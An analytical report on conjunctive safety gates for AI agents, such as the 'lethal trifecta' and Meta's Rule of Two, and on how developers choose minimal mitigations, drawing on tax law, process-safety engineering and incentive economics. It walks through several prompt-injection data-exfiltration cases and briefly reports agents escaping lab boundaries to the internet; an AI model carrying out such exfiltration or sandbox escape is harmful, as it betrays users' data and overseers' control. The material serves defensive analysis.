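# How developers respond to safety gates that a single mitigation can lift

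## Gates that lift when one condition is removed

A conjunctive gate is a safety rule that gives a high-risk verdict only when all of several listed conditions hold. If any one condition stops holding, the verdict and the duties attached to it are lifted, however bad the other conditions remain. Security guidance for AI agents, which are programs that let a language model use tools such as email or a web browser, includes rules of this kind, and the European Union's AI Act has an exemption with a related structure. A developer who needs to make only one change has an obvious reason to choose the easiest, which may leave most of the danger in place. Nobody appears to have measured directly how AI developers respond to such gates. The evidence comes from related cases in tax, employment law and software security, some more closely related than others.

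### The lethal trifecta

The clearest example is the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns users against giving an agent all three at once. A language model receives everything the agent takes in, from its owner's request to the text of a web page, as a single stream, and it cannot reliably tell which instructions carry authority. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a page or an email and have a fair chance that the agent will follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

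Each condition supplies one step of the theft. Untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions to the agent, private data gives the attacker something to steal, and an outbound channel lets the data leave. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, though an agent that still reads untrusted content may still follow the attacker's instructions. An email assistant commonly has all three, since it reads private mail, can send messages, and takes in whatever strangers write to it.

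*ASTELD* (2026), a classification framework for AI agents, applies the test to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. OpenClaw meets all three conditions. Drawing on a security analysis by Microsoft, the paper attributes this to OpenClaw's architecture rather than a bug. The model that reads untrusted text is in the same security domain as the tools, which have full system privileges.

The pattern predates agents. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* (*Chromium Docs*), which Willison (2025) dates to 2019, lets browser programmers combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the idea to agents. It lists three properties similar to Willison's and allows an agent no more than two per session without human supervision or another reliable check.

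### The logic of the gate

Call the trifecta's conditions C1, C2 and C3. The gate is then:

high-risk = C1 and C2 and C3

Denying an "and" statement gives an "or" statement about the denials (logicians know this as De Morgan's law), so:

cleared = (not C1) or (not C2) or (not C3)

Each of the three conditions either holds or does not, which makes eight possible combinations. The agent is high-risk only when all three hold. The other seven combinations are clear. Two conditions hold in three of them, one holds in another three, and none holds in the last. A developer has three exits from the high-risk combination, where an exit is a single change that makes one condition false.

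A rule-writer who adds a condition to make a gate more precise also adds a way to lift it. A gate with five conditions covers one combination in 32, and developers can lift it by removing any one of the five. The trifecta, with three conditions, covers one combination in eight, but it may catch a larger share of useful agents because they are especially likely to meet all three. Access to private data, for example, is, as Willison says, among the most common reasons for giving a model tools.

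A plain gate of this kind also doesn't account for how much an agent can access. An agent with no outbound channel passes whether it can read a single calendar or can read every file in a company and browse the whole web.

In this report, a "conjunctive gate" is one like the trifecta, which returns a high-risk verdict only when every condition holds, so a developer can clear the system by removing one of them. Some writers use the same vocabulary for the opposite rule, which permits a system only if it passes every check. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a "gate conjunction" that blocks an agent's action if any mandatory check fails or returns unknown. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026), on models that monitor drivers' eyes, multiplies three pass-or-fail indicators together, so a single zero makes a model ineligible. *From governance principles to conjunctive deployment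 rules* (2026) uses "conjunctive gate architectures" for a scheme in which a good result in one domain cannot make up for a failure in another.

The all-must-pass rule misses any fault that none of its checks detect. On 124 test cases that another vendor's model wrote without seeing the checks, Zabolotnii's rule let through 35 of 79 planted faults. The paper observes that no decision rule can reveal a missing detector. Conjunctive gates have the same weakness, because they cover only the conditions their authors thought to list.

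### Removing, weakening and redescribing

When a safety gate applies only if several conditions all hold, a developer can remove one condition, weaken it just enough to get credit for mitigating it, or redescribe the system so that the condition seems absent. All three can produce the same "cleared" result on paper.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached users in June 2026, comes close to removing one condition cleanly. It limits the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker, but OpenAI says it does not keep malicious text away from the model. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, approves of it because the mechanism appears to be deterministic, rather than relying on an AI judge that the same attacker might fool. OpenAI's security chief said that the mode is not meant for everyone because it removes some functionality.

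That drawback gives developers a reason to weaken a condition instead of removing it. Whether this is enough to lift the gate depends on the credit rule, the part of a gate that says what evidence a measure needs in order to count. A gate might, for example, give credit for any list of approved outbound addresses. Anthropic's office agent Claude Cowork had such a list, but researchers found that files could be sent out through Anthropic's own address, which was on it. Google's coding tool Antigravity also had a list, and its defaults included a public site that anyone can use to log incoming requests. Nothing in Willison's accounts suggests that either company meant its list only for show, but a credit rule that required only a list would have passed both.

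Human approval can also look stronger than it is. Meta accepts it as a way to run an agent that has all three properties, but warns that a user may confirm a warning blindly. In an Anthropic test that Willison reports, 1,053 paid developers worked through a session in which one permission prompt had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. That refusal rate is best treated as rough, because Anthropic was making the case for its automated alternative, which it says would have blocked 89% of those actions, and paid testers may guard a test session less carefully than their own files. Still, an approval step that about six in seven people approve is a token mitigation, which satisfies the gate but barely reduces the risk. A robust mitigation, by contrast, keeps working against an adversary, in real use and over time.

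Redescription changes the account of a system but not the system itself, often through the choice of which unit to assess. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied "skills", the add-ons that users install to give an agent new abilities. Their scanner checks for ten forbidden patterns, each a small conjunctive gate. One pattern, for example, flags anything that can both read files and send data over the network. Of 1,520 skills from a public registry, 651 passed when scanned singly. Those 651 make 211,575 pairs, and when the researchers pooled the abilities of each pair, 22.25% of the pairs matched at least one pattern. From a human audit of 200 sampled matches, the researchers estimated that only 18.2% of the matches were real risks, but scanning skills one at a time would miss all of them.

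The developers in that registry may not have been trying to evade the gate, since different people write the skills and users combine them. But a single developer who decides whether the gate applies to the component, the agent or the whole product can get the same result deliberately. Meta applies its rule to each session, and an agent may switch from one pair of properties to another by starting a new session with an empty context. This separates the properties if nothing carries over. However, *ASTELD* notes that an attacker who gets into OpenClaw can alter its memory files and so survive a restart. For an agent built like that, a new session would meet the rule without actually separating the conditions.

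### Minimal, creative and symbolic compliance

Lawyers and accountants were redescribing things to avoid rules long before AI agents existed. The socio-legal scholar McBarnet (2001), in *When compliance is not the solution but the problem*, gives an example from British payroll tax. Employers in finance paid bonuses in shares, which escaped national insurance contributions. The government then extended the charge to any payment in a "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". A payment had to meet both conditions to be charged, so employers switched to fine wine, which has a clear value and sells quickly but is not traded on a recognised exchange.

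McBarnet calls this creative compliance, which means meeting the letter of a law while defeating the policy behind it. She compares it with three other responses to a tax bill: paying willingly (committed compliance), paying under protest (capitulative compliance) and hiding the money (non-compliance). Creative compliance is distinctive because its users can defend it as legal. A scheme may lose in court without anyone calling it fraud, and McBarnet has described "fraud insurance" as one function of creative compliance. She adds that the line between it and fraud is not always clear, and quotes an Australian tax commissioner's remark that some arrangements were "edging to the fraudulent".

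Minimal compliance is a broader and less loaded term. It means doing the least that satisfies the wording of a rule, and it need not involve bad intent or much thought. A hurried team may choose the easiest way to meet the requirement. Fraud requires a false statement about the facts, such as declaring that an agent has no outbound channel while knowing that it has one. A developer who truthfully reports a leaky list of approved addresses, when the rule asks only for a list, is complying minimally.

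Minimal compliance is harder to tell from sensible economy, because both lead a developer to choose the easiest mitigation. According to Willison's *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, the outbound channel is generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove. A developer who closes it properly for that reason has stopped the data theft without wasting effort, so choosing the easiest mitigation is not by itself evidence of evasion. A better test is whether the developer would keep the measure if the gate disappeared but the danger remained. A thrifty developer would keep it because it still prevents harm, while one who wanted only to satisfy the gate would drop it.

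Vague wording can produce a gap similar to the one McBarnet's employers found in precise wording. Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, asks why discrimination persists in American workplaces when virtually every company has a policy against it. Part of her answer is that civil rights law is broad and ambiguous, so managers decide what it means in daily practice, and they often settle on largely symbolic policies, manuals and training programmes. Courts then treat these structures as a sign of fair treatment without examining whether they work. In a gate, this kind of symbolic compliance comes from giving credit for a measure's existence rather than its effect. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, finds the same weakness across environmental, securities and health care law in the United States, where organisations can reduce or escape liability by showing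 that they have "effective" internal compliance structures, although there is little evidence that such structures deter misconduct.

### What makes another case comparable

None of these people was building AI, so their behaviour carries over only as far as their situation resembles a developer's at a conjunctive gate. Four features decide how close the resemblance is:

- One measure suffices. If the rule demands several, the temptation to do only the cheapest disappears, though each measure may still be thin.
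- The developer chooses which measure. If a regulator names it, there is no choice between exits to predict.
- The check on quality is weak. A strict examiner would refuse credit to the token version, and cheapness would then matter much less.
- Delay is costly. A developer with months to spare can afford a slow, robust mitigation, and one with a launch date next week may not be able to.

The fine-wine bonuses are a good comparison for these gates because there was a choice of measures and one was enough. Another of McBarnet's cases, the "orphan subsidiary", is a poor comparison because it required two. British company law in the 1980s counted company B as a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of its board. A parent that wanted to keep B's debts out of its accounts therefore had to avoid both conditions. It could do so by splitting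 the shares equally with its bank and letting each side appoint half the directors, then giving its own directors two votes each. Well-advised companies took both measures. The case is good evidence of how skilled advisers can get around a definition, but it is poor evidence of which measure a developer picks when any one is enough.

The employers Edelman studied resemble developers facing these gates mainly in that the check on them was weak. Nothing in her account suggests that adopting a single policy ended a company's legal duties, the way a single mitigation can lift a gate.

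The trifecta has the right logic, since removing one condition lifts the gate, and Meta expressly leaves developers to compare designs by the friction and lost capability each brings. It is a mixed case on quality, because no authority grades the mitigation but attackers and security researchers do, often within weeks and in public. A developer who relies on a leaky list of addresses therefore risks exposure in a way that an employer with an idle anti-discrimination policy mostly does not. The legal cases help least on delay, because none of McBarnet's schemes depended on a launch date and the companies she studied had time to consult leading counsel.

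## Deciding whether one mitigation is enough

A gate that lifts after a single change can be sound. If harm needs every listed condition, removing one of them stops it, and a second measure would add work without preventing any more harm. But it is hard to know whether the list covers the harm and whether the developer has removed the condition. Engineers at chemical and nuclear plants have dealt with both problems for decades, and AI developers can learn from their methods and mistakes.

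### The case for a single mitigation

Safety engineers set out this reasoning in a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and traces it back to its causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued the standard text, the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981). NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) described it as the leading technical source on the method.

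Analysts use the fault tree to find minimal cut sets. *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA) Overview*, by the software company PTC, defines a minimal cut set as a smallest group of events that together cause the unwanted one. The three conditions of the lethal trifecta form the only such set for data theft, so removing any one of them is enough. More generally, one mitigation is enough when it removes at least one event from every minimal cut set for the harm.

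Letting the developer choose the mitigation keeps the cost down, because the cheapest exit differs from product to product. Meta illustrates this with three hypothetical agents:

- A travel assistant has to search the web and hold the user's personal details, so its developer restricts what it can do and send.
- A research browser has to fill in forms on any site it finds, so it runs in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) without the user's logged-in sessions.
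- An internal coding agent has to change a company's live systems, so its developer restricts what it reads.

A rule that made every developer close the outbound channel would ruin the research browser, although the travel assistant could live with it.

Removal is also more reliable than filtering. Vendors sell "guardrail" filters that supposedly catch 95% of prompt injection attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in security. He later said the same of 99%, because an attacker will look for the 1% that gets through. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300. A real attacker can do better by learning from each failure. If an agent has no outbound channel, repeated attempts don't make data theft more likely.

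Willison objected to an article in the *Economist* which argued that AI engineers should work like the Victorians, who overbuilt their bridges because they couldn't trust their iron. He said this approach does not suit security, because an attacker looks for the weak point, whereas flaws in iron are random. His *New prompt injection papers* (2025) cites a study in which researchers broke twelve published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero.

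Filters have improved since then. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that none of 720 prompt injection attempts, spread over 72 scenarios, succeeded against three of its models running with its automated approval system. It had commissioned the tests from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% if all 720 attempts count as independent, or about 4% if only the 72 scenarios do. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any version of the system could stop one attack he describes, which works through a malicious software package. A filter this good may well be more useful than a badly executed removal, but it only makes attacks less likely to succeed.

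### Meta's Rule of Two and the word "safe"

Meta published its Agents Rule of Two in October 2025 as an interim measure, to apply until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Its three properties are:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

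"Changing state" means doing something with a lasting effect, such as deleting a file or making a booking. An agent with all three needs human approval or another reliable check, though human approval is often a weak safeguard.

Meta's rule is stricter than the trifecta because B and C each contain the word "or". To remove C, "change state or communicate externally", a developer has to remove both abilities. An agent that can delete files but cannot send anything out does not meet the trifecta's conditions, but it still has property C under Meta's rule.

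Willison welcomed the change because it filled a gap in his own rule. The trifecta covers only data theft, and a hijacked agent can do worse things than leak data. But he disagreed with Meta's original diagram, which showed three overlapping circles under the title "Choose Two", with "Danger" where all three met and "Safe" where any two did. In an online discussion of his review, *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that an agent with A and C can still do harm without access to anything private or sensitive. He added that an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

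One of the Meta post's authors replied that the concern was entirely valid. Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and the author explained that the rule is a minimum bar for preventing the most severe results of prompt injection, not a sufficient level of security. The author also said that B includes any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can write and send freely only where nothing important to its user is at stake, as in a tight sandbox. As of June 2026, the post included no dated revision of the rule itself.

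The clarification answers part of the objection, because a hijacker cannot use the agent to damage the user's files or accounts if the agent cannot reach them. But this restriction does not protect other people. Meta's research browser can fill in forms on any website, so a hijacker could use it to send spam to strangers. Meta lists spam among the threats that the rule does not address.

### Harms that need fewer conditions

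The dispute comes down to whether the list of conditions is complete. A gate can describe one harm exactly and still clear a system that is dangerous in another way. Spam, misleading answers and the agent's own mistakes are all on Meta's list of things the rule does not cover, and each needs fewer than three of the properties:

| Harm | Properties needed | Exits that prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker steals the user's data | A, B and C | Removing A, B or C |
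| An attacker uses the agent to spam strangers | A and C | Removing A or C |
| Hostile text makes the agent give its user a false answer | A | Removing A |
| The agent deletes a live database by mistake | B and C | Removing B or C |

No exit in the table prevents all four harms. Removing untrusted input prevents every attack, but an agent can still make a mistake without an attacker. If a gate is meant only to prevent data theft, all three exits work equally well. A gate presented as identifying "high-risk agents" also needs to cover the other harms, and in that case the developer's choice of exit affects which harms remain possible.

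The conditions may also be hard to separate in practice. Meta suggests that an email assistant could remove property A by reading only messages from trustworthy senders. In notes on Meta's post, a security researcher asks how the assistant would tell untrusted spam from sensitive private mail, since both arrive in the same inbox. Even a trusted friend may forward a message that an attacker wrote.

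### Conditions that are only reduced

Meta classes its travel assistant as an agent with properties A and B only. The assistant can still make bookings after the user confirms them and visit web addresses from trusted sources. These restrictions narrow property C without removing it, but it counts as absent under the rule. The security researcher who annotated the post noticed this and rather liked the approach, which leaves the agent more useful than cutting off the channel would.

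Whether one restriction is enough depends on how tight it is, and one that looks tight can still let data out. Anthropic's Claude had a tool for reading web pages that was supposed to open an address only if the user had typed it or Claude's search tool had returned it, so an attacker couldn't tell Claude to add stolen data to the end of an address and visit it. But the tool would also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul, whose account Willison reported in July 2026, built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet, with instructions for Claude to find the user's profile by following the links letter by letter. The sequence of pages Claude requested spelled out the answer, and Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following those links.

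In that case the outbound channel carried only one letter per request, but that was enough to leak the data that mattered. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a different leak, because it let an agent send email without approval as long as the message went to the user's own inbox. The messages could contain images stored on outside websites, and opening a message made the user's computer request those images. An attacker could hide data in the request. The developers of both products had good reasons to think they had controlled the channel.

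Partial restrictions can still be useful, but a developer who relies on one can't use the argument for clean removal. The developer instead has to consider how often the restriction fails, and against whom.

### Conditions that come back

A condition that a developer has completely removed can return later, sometimes without any change to the agent. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, let its pages load images only from a list of trusted domains, but one domain had expired while still on the list. Researchers at Noma Security registered it, hid instructions in a sales enquiry form, and got the company's AI agent to send them customers' details inside an image address. Salesforce corrected the list and added a second control on outbound links.

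Users can also bring a condition back. Willison aimed his original warning about the trifecta largely at people who combine tools from different suppliers, because each supplier can secure only its own product. An agent that launches without an outbound channel may gain one when its owner connects a calendar or chat service.

The agent itself may also find a way around a barrier. NVIDIA says that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported within a few weeks in summer 2026 that advanced agents had gone beyond their intended boundaries. This included finding an unexpected route from a lab environment to the open internet. A gate that relies on "no internet access" as a fixed property of a system would not cover this.

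Meta's rule allows the conditions to change during a session. An agent may browse the web and then open internal systems, provided that it switches off communication before opening them and cannot switch it back on. Because the agent may already have read hostile text by then, the design depends on communication staying off for the rest of the session. A developer who wants credit for this design needs to show that the agent cannot restore communication.

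Safeguards at industrial plants can also lapse. At BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 1987, high-pressure gas broke through into a vessel that could not withstand it, and the vessel exploded. An automatic trip should have closed the valve that let the gas through. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, in *The Hydrocracker Explosion and Fire at BP Oil, Grangemouth Refinery*, found that someone had disconnected the trip several years earlier.

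### How process engineers give credit for a safeguard

The chemical industry uses layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how much credit each safeguard deserves. The analyst estimates how often something goes wrong, multiplies that by the chance that each layer of protection fails, and compares the result with a target. If operators overfill a fuel tank once every ten years and two independent layers each fail one time in ten, fuel escapes about once every thousand years. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) published the standard text, *Layer of Protection Analysis: Simplified Process Risk Assessment*, in 2001.

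A safeguard gets a number in this sum only if it passes certain tests. In AIChE's *LOPA*, a short guide to the method, there are three:

- **Effectiveness:** the safeguard actually prevents the harm when it works as designed.
- **Independence:** it shares no components with other layers and does not rely on whatever went wrong in the first place.
- **Auditability:** someone can check that it works.

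Effectiveness, independence and auditability would serve well as tests of whether a mitigation should count toward lifting an AI safety gate. A list of approved addresses is not effective if one of the addresses accepts uploads from anyone. An AI filter that reads the same hostile text as the agent may not be independent of it, since text that fools one may fool the other. Nobody else can audit a setting that only the developer can see. Whether a mitigation passes these tests also depends on the harm. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, notes that a safeguard may qualify in one accident scenario and not in another. Similarly, a sandbox without private data protects against data theft but not against spam.

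The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005 shows why safeguards need to be independent of each other. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by the regulators of major hazard sites, describes a petrol tank whose protection depended on one unreliable gauge and one switch. The tank had three alarms at different levels, but all of them took their readings from the gauge, so they stayed silent when it stuck. The separate switch should then have shut off the flow, but it didn't work because the contractors had not fitted the padlock needed to hold its lever in the working position. They thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped, and the explosion injured over 40 people. Independent auditors had examined the site's systems for managing tank filling before the explosion.

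The three gauge alarms are an example of common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards at once. After the explosion, fuel companies sent LOPA studies to the regulator. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) assessed 15 of them in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. Many failed to show that their layers were independent, often because the same level sensor or controller appeared to serve more than one layer. All 15 took failure rates from a published standard without enough justification. None explained how its analysts had identified the events that could start an overfill, so a reader could not tell whether any were missing.

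Some of the credit was undeserved. One company multiplied its risk by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures, which together made the calculated risk ten times smaller. The reviewers said neither should count. Another company calculated that it needed no further protection, but the reviewers found errors that could reverse this conclusion. The company later decided to install a more reliable automatic system.

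Most of these mistakes seem to have been honest. Eleven of the 15 studies recommended better protection, which would be surprising if the companies were trying to avoid the expense. The reviewers also worked only from documents and warned that some of their comments might be wrong. For AI gates, the studies are good evidence that competent people can unintentionally give a safeguard too much credit, but they provide little evidence of how often a developer would do so on purpose.

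The problems continued after the regulator and industry produced new guidance. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes a study in which one operator read a tank's level and a second checked it by hand. The analysts gave each operator an error rate of one in a thousand and multiplied the two to get one in a million. But two people who work together at the same site can easily make the same mistake. If only a tenth of their errors are shared, the combined rate is 0.0001 + 0.0009², or about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the study's figure. The official guidance warned that a second check may sometimes bring no improvement.

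### Comparing one barrier with several

A developer who cannot remove a condition cleanly has to choose between imperfect barriers. One good barrier might let through 5% of attacks, while three poor ones might each let through 20%. If the poor barriers' failures are completely independent, the chance that an attack gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, which is about a sixth of the good barrier's rate.

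Shared failures quickly reduce that advantage. Suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a common cause. That cause defeats all three at once in 2% of attacks (a tenth of 20%). The remaining 18% of failures are independent, and they coincide in 0.18³, or about 0.6%, of attacks. The total is about 2.6%, more than three times the figure for independent barriers, and over three-quarters of it comes from the common cause. The same sum for other shares gives:

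| Share of failures in common | Sum | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2³ | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.02 + 0.18³ | About 2.6% |
| 23% | 0.046 + 0.154³ | About 5% |
| 50% | 0.1 + 0.1³ | About 10% |
| All | 0.2 | 20% |

Once the barriers share a little under a quarter of their failures, they do no better than the single 5% barrier. Three filters based on the same language model could easily share more than that, although nobody can know the figure without testing them together. Adding a barrier of a different kind, such as a blocked network connection, should help more than another filter.

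The calculations also assume that an attack is a random event, like a stuck gauge. A determined attacker can choose an input that defeats all the barriers, and can keep trying. Even the 0.8% arrangement would have about a 55% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts. This is a good reason to prefer clean removal where possible, and it also limits how much a rule can achieve by requiring two barriers instead of one.

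Some dangers have no condition that a developer can cleanly remove. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced AI, gives the example of models that might help someone make a biological weapon. The relevant knowledge also supports vaccine research, so removing all of it would badly damage the model's legitimate uses, and a model may infer some of what its developers left out. According to the Forum, developers typically combine several safeguards and test them both individually and together, since safeguards that work alone can still leave a weakness when combined.

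## Predicting which mitigation a developer will choose

Every mitigation that lifts a plain conjunctive gate earns the same credit, so a developer gains nothing at the gate by choosing a stronger one. The choice then depends on how much of a burden each option places on the developer. A simple model of those burdens can predict which mitigation a developer will pick, and how much would have to change before another became more attractive.

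### A model of the choice

For each available mitigation, the developer adds up three costs:

private cost = direct cost + delay cost + s × remaining harm

The direct cost covers engineering time, licences and equipment. The delay cost is the number of days the mitigation postpones the launch, multiplied by the value of the business lost per day. The remaining harm is the residual risk in money terms, which is the chance of an accident after mitigation multiplied by the loss it would cause. Some or all of this harm may fall on other people. The letter s stands for the share, from 0 to 1, that the developer expects to bear, for example through lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

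The developer picks the mitigation with the lowest private cost. Credit at the gate doesn't appear in the formula because it is the same for every option. Setting s to 1 gives the cost to society because it counts all the harm, whoever bears it. A developer who bears only part of the harm may therefore choose a mitigation that costs society more than another option would.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. An AI agent meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta and has a 10% chance each year of a data theft that would cost $20 million, so the expected harm is $2 million a year. Each day of delay costs the developer $50,000. A gate bars the launch until the developer has removed one condition, and its credit rule accepts any of these measures:

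- **An input filter** counts as removing untrusted content. It costs $20,000, takes 3 days and cuts the risk by 20%.
- **A list of permitted destinations** counts as closing the outbound channel. It costs $150,000, takes 15 days and cuts the risk by 80%.
- **Data separation** counts as removing access to private data. It costs $600,000, takes 60 days and cuts the risk by 95%.

The filter costs $20,000 plus three days of delay at $50,000 each, or $170,000 in all. It leaves 80% of the expected harm, which is $1.6 million. The same sums for each option give:

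| Mitigation | Cost to a developer bearing no harm | Remaining harm in a year | Cost including all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | $0.17m | $1.60m | $1.77m |
| List of destinations | $0.90m | $0.40m | $1.30m |
| Data separation | $3.60m | $0.10m | $3.70m |

A developer who bears none of the harm chooses the filter, although the list is best for society. The developer prefers the list only when its private cost is lower:

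0.90 + 0.4s < 0.17 + 1.6s

This simplifies to 0.73 < 1.2s, so the better safeguard is worth buying only if the developer expects to bear more than about 61% of the harm.

Data separation is the most robust option, but it is a bad choice for everyone here. It costs $2.7 million more than the list and prevents only another $0.3 million of expected harm. Its total cost to society is $3.70 million, compared with $2 million for launching with no safeguard. A rule-writer who insisted on the strongest available measure would therefore be making a mistake.

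The result also depends on how long the agent stays in use. If it runs for two years with the same safeguard, the list prevents twice as much harm for the same initial cost, and the threshold for s falls to about 0.30. If the developer plans to retire the agent after six months, the filter becomes the best choice for society too.

Even the filter reduces the cost to society. Without the gate, a developer with an s of 0 would install nothing, and that cost would be $2 million instead of $1.77 million. But the gate may not help when several companies react to one another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models companies that invest in both performance and safety along a chain of AI development. In that model, weak regulation can leave safety lower than no regulation would.

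### Slack and liability

Slack is the number of working days available for a mitigation before it delays the launch. Suppose the developer in the example starts 15 days early. The filter and the list then cause no delay, so they cost only $20,000 and $150,000. The developer prefers the list when s is above about 0.11, because 0.15 + 0.4s is then less than 0.02 + 1.6s. Data separation is still far too expensive because it delays the launch by 45 days.

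Smaller amounts of slack have smaller effects:

| Slack | Share of harm above which the developer prefers the list |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 days | 0.61 |
| 6 days | 0.48 |
| 9 days | 0.36 |
| 12 days | 0.23 |
| 15 days or more | 0.11 |

The first three days make no difference, because both options need them. Each day after that cuts the extra cost of the list by $50,000, which lowers the threshold by about four percentage points.

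Slack and liability can substitute for each other because liability gives the developer a financial reason to avoid the harm that the list prevents, while slack reduces the cost of doing so. The list costs $730,000 more than the filter, and $600,000 of that comes from 12 more days of delay. A developer who bears 40% of the harm would choose the filter with no slack and the list with nine days of slack.

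Slack cannot replace liability completely. Even with unlimited time, the list costs $130,000 more to build than the filter, so a developer who pays for none of the harm still chooses the filter. Liability could work without slack in this example, but only if the developer expected to pay for most of the harm. The calculation assumes that a team with spare days uses them for the mitigation rather than new features.

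### Effort moves to what the gate measures

The choice between the filter and the list is an example of a general problem that economists call multitasking. An employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. The leading example in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics of this feared that teachers would drill pupils in the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

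Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding the measured task can be worse than offering no reward. In their example, the owner of a house being remodelled can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. The proof assumes that the builder will willingly work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how they are split between speed and quality. It also assumes that the job is worthless to the owner if no time goes to quality. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the builder than an hour spent on quality, so the builder spends every hour on speed and the owner gets nothing of value. The best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus.

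At a gate, the measured task is getting a condition marked as absent, and the unmeasured task is making the agent safer. This resembles the builder's case, except that a gate gives all its credit at once, while the builder's bonus keeps rewarding extra effort on speed. After passing, a developer gets no more credit for further work on the paperwork, so one who cares about safety can improve the safeguard without losing anything at the gate.

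The result also depends on the two tasks competing for the same time. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that if work on the measured task makes the other task easier, the reward for the measured task should be stronger. For instance, a list of every outbound connection is evidence for the gate, and engineers can also use it to decide what to block. A gate that requires this kind of work is less likely to distract a developer from safety.

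Their paper also explains the exchange between slack and liability in general terms. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for competing tasks. Liability rewards harm reduction directly, while slack removes some of the penalty for spending time on it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study an evaluator who sees only results, such as marks, and not the work behind them. If someone can get better results by moving effort from the wanted activity to an unwanted one, no reasonable scoring rule based on those results will make the wanted activity worthwhile. Otherwise, a weighted sum of the results is enough to encourage the wanted activity.

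Their classroom example has a test and homework. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of study adds two marks to each, while an hour of cheating adds three marks to only one. If the teacher grades only the test, cheating earns more per hour, three marks to two. Grading both makes study the better choice, by four marks to three. A gate that records only whether a condition is absent is like grading only the test. The filter and the list both pass, and the filter takes less effort.

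So far the example has assumed that the gate will certainly accept the filter. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who want to pass a threshold but may fail. They can manipulate their score or make a real improvement, which costs more and tends to raise the score further. Someone who could pass for certain by improving will still manipulate if the chance that manipulation fails is smaller than the extra cost of improving, measured as a fraction of what passing is worth. People close to the threshold are therefore the most tempted to manipulate, because a small and uncertain boost will probably be enough.

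Failure costs even less for a developer who can try again. If a reviewer rejects the filter in the worked example, the developer loses $170,000 and can still build the list for $900,000. A developer who bears none of the harm saves money on average by trying the filter first unless the chance of rejection exceeds about 81%, so an occasional strict reviewer would not change that decision.

### Reputation and the identity of the victim

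The prediction that developers will choose the filter depends on a low s, and reputation can raise s well above what the law alone would impose. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) examines 40 penalties imposed on listed companies or their subsidiaries in Britain between 2001 and January 2011. The authorities normally announced each case only once, after fixing the penalty, which made the market's reaction unusually easy to isolate. The researchers subtracted fines and compensation from the fall in a company's market value and treated the rest as damage to its reputation. On average, this damage was nearly nine times the fines.

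But the damage depended on whom the misconduct had hurt. In the 26 cases that harmed customers or investors, the reputational loss averaged 2.31% of a company's market value. In the 14 cases that harmed outsiders, for instance through weak controls against money laundering, there was no significant reputational loss. Larger companies also lost proportionately less.

Pollution fits the same pattern. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental rules lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so reputational damage explains little of the loss. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis on newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

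If AI companies face similar reactions, the same developer could have a high s for one harm and a low s for another. Customers can leave if an attacker steals their data, but strangers who receive spam from a hijacked agent aren't customers the developer could lose. The developer might then choose a robust mitigation against data theft and a token one against spam.

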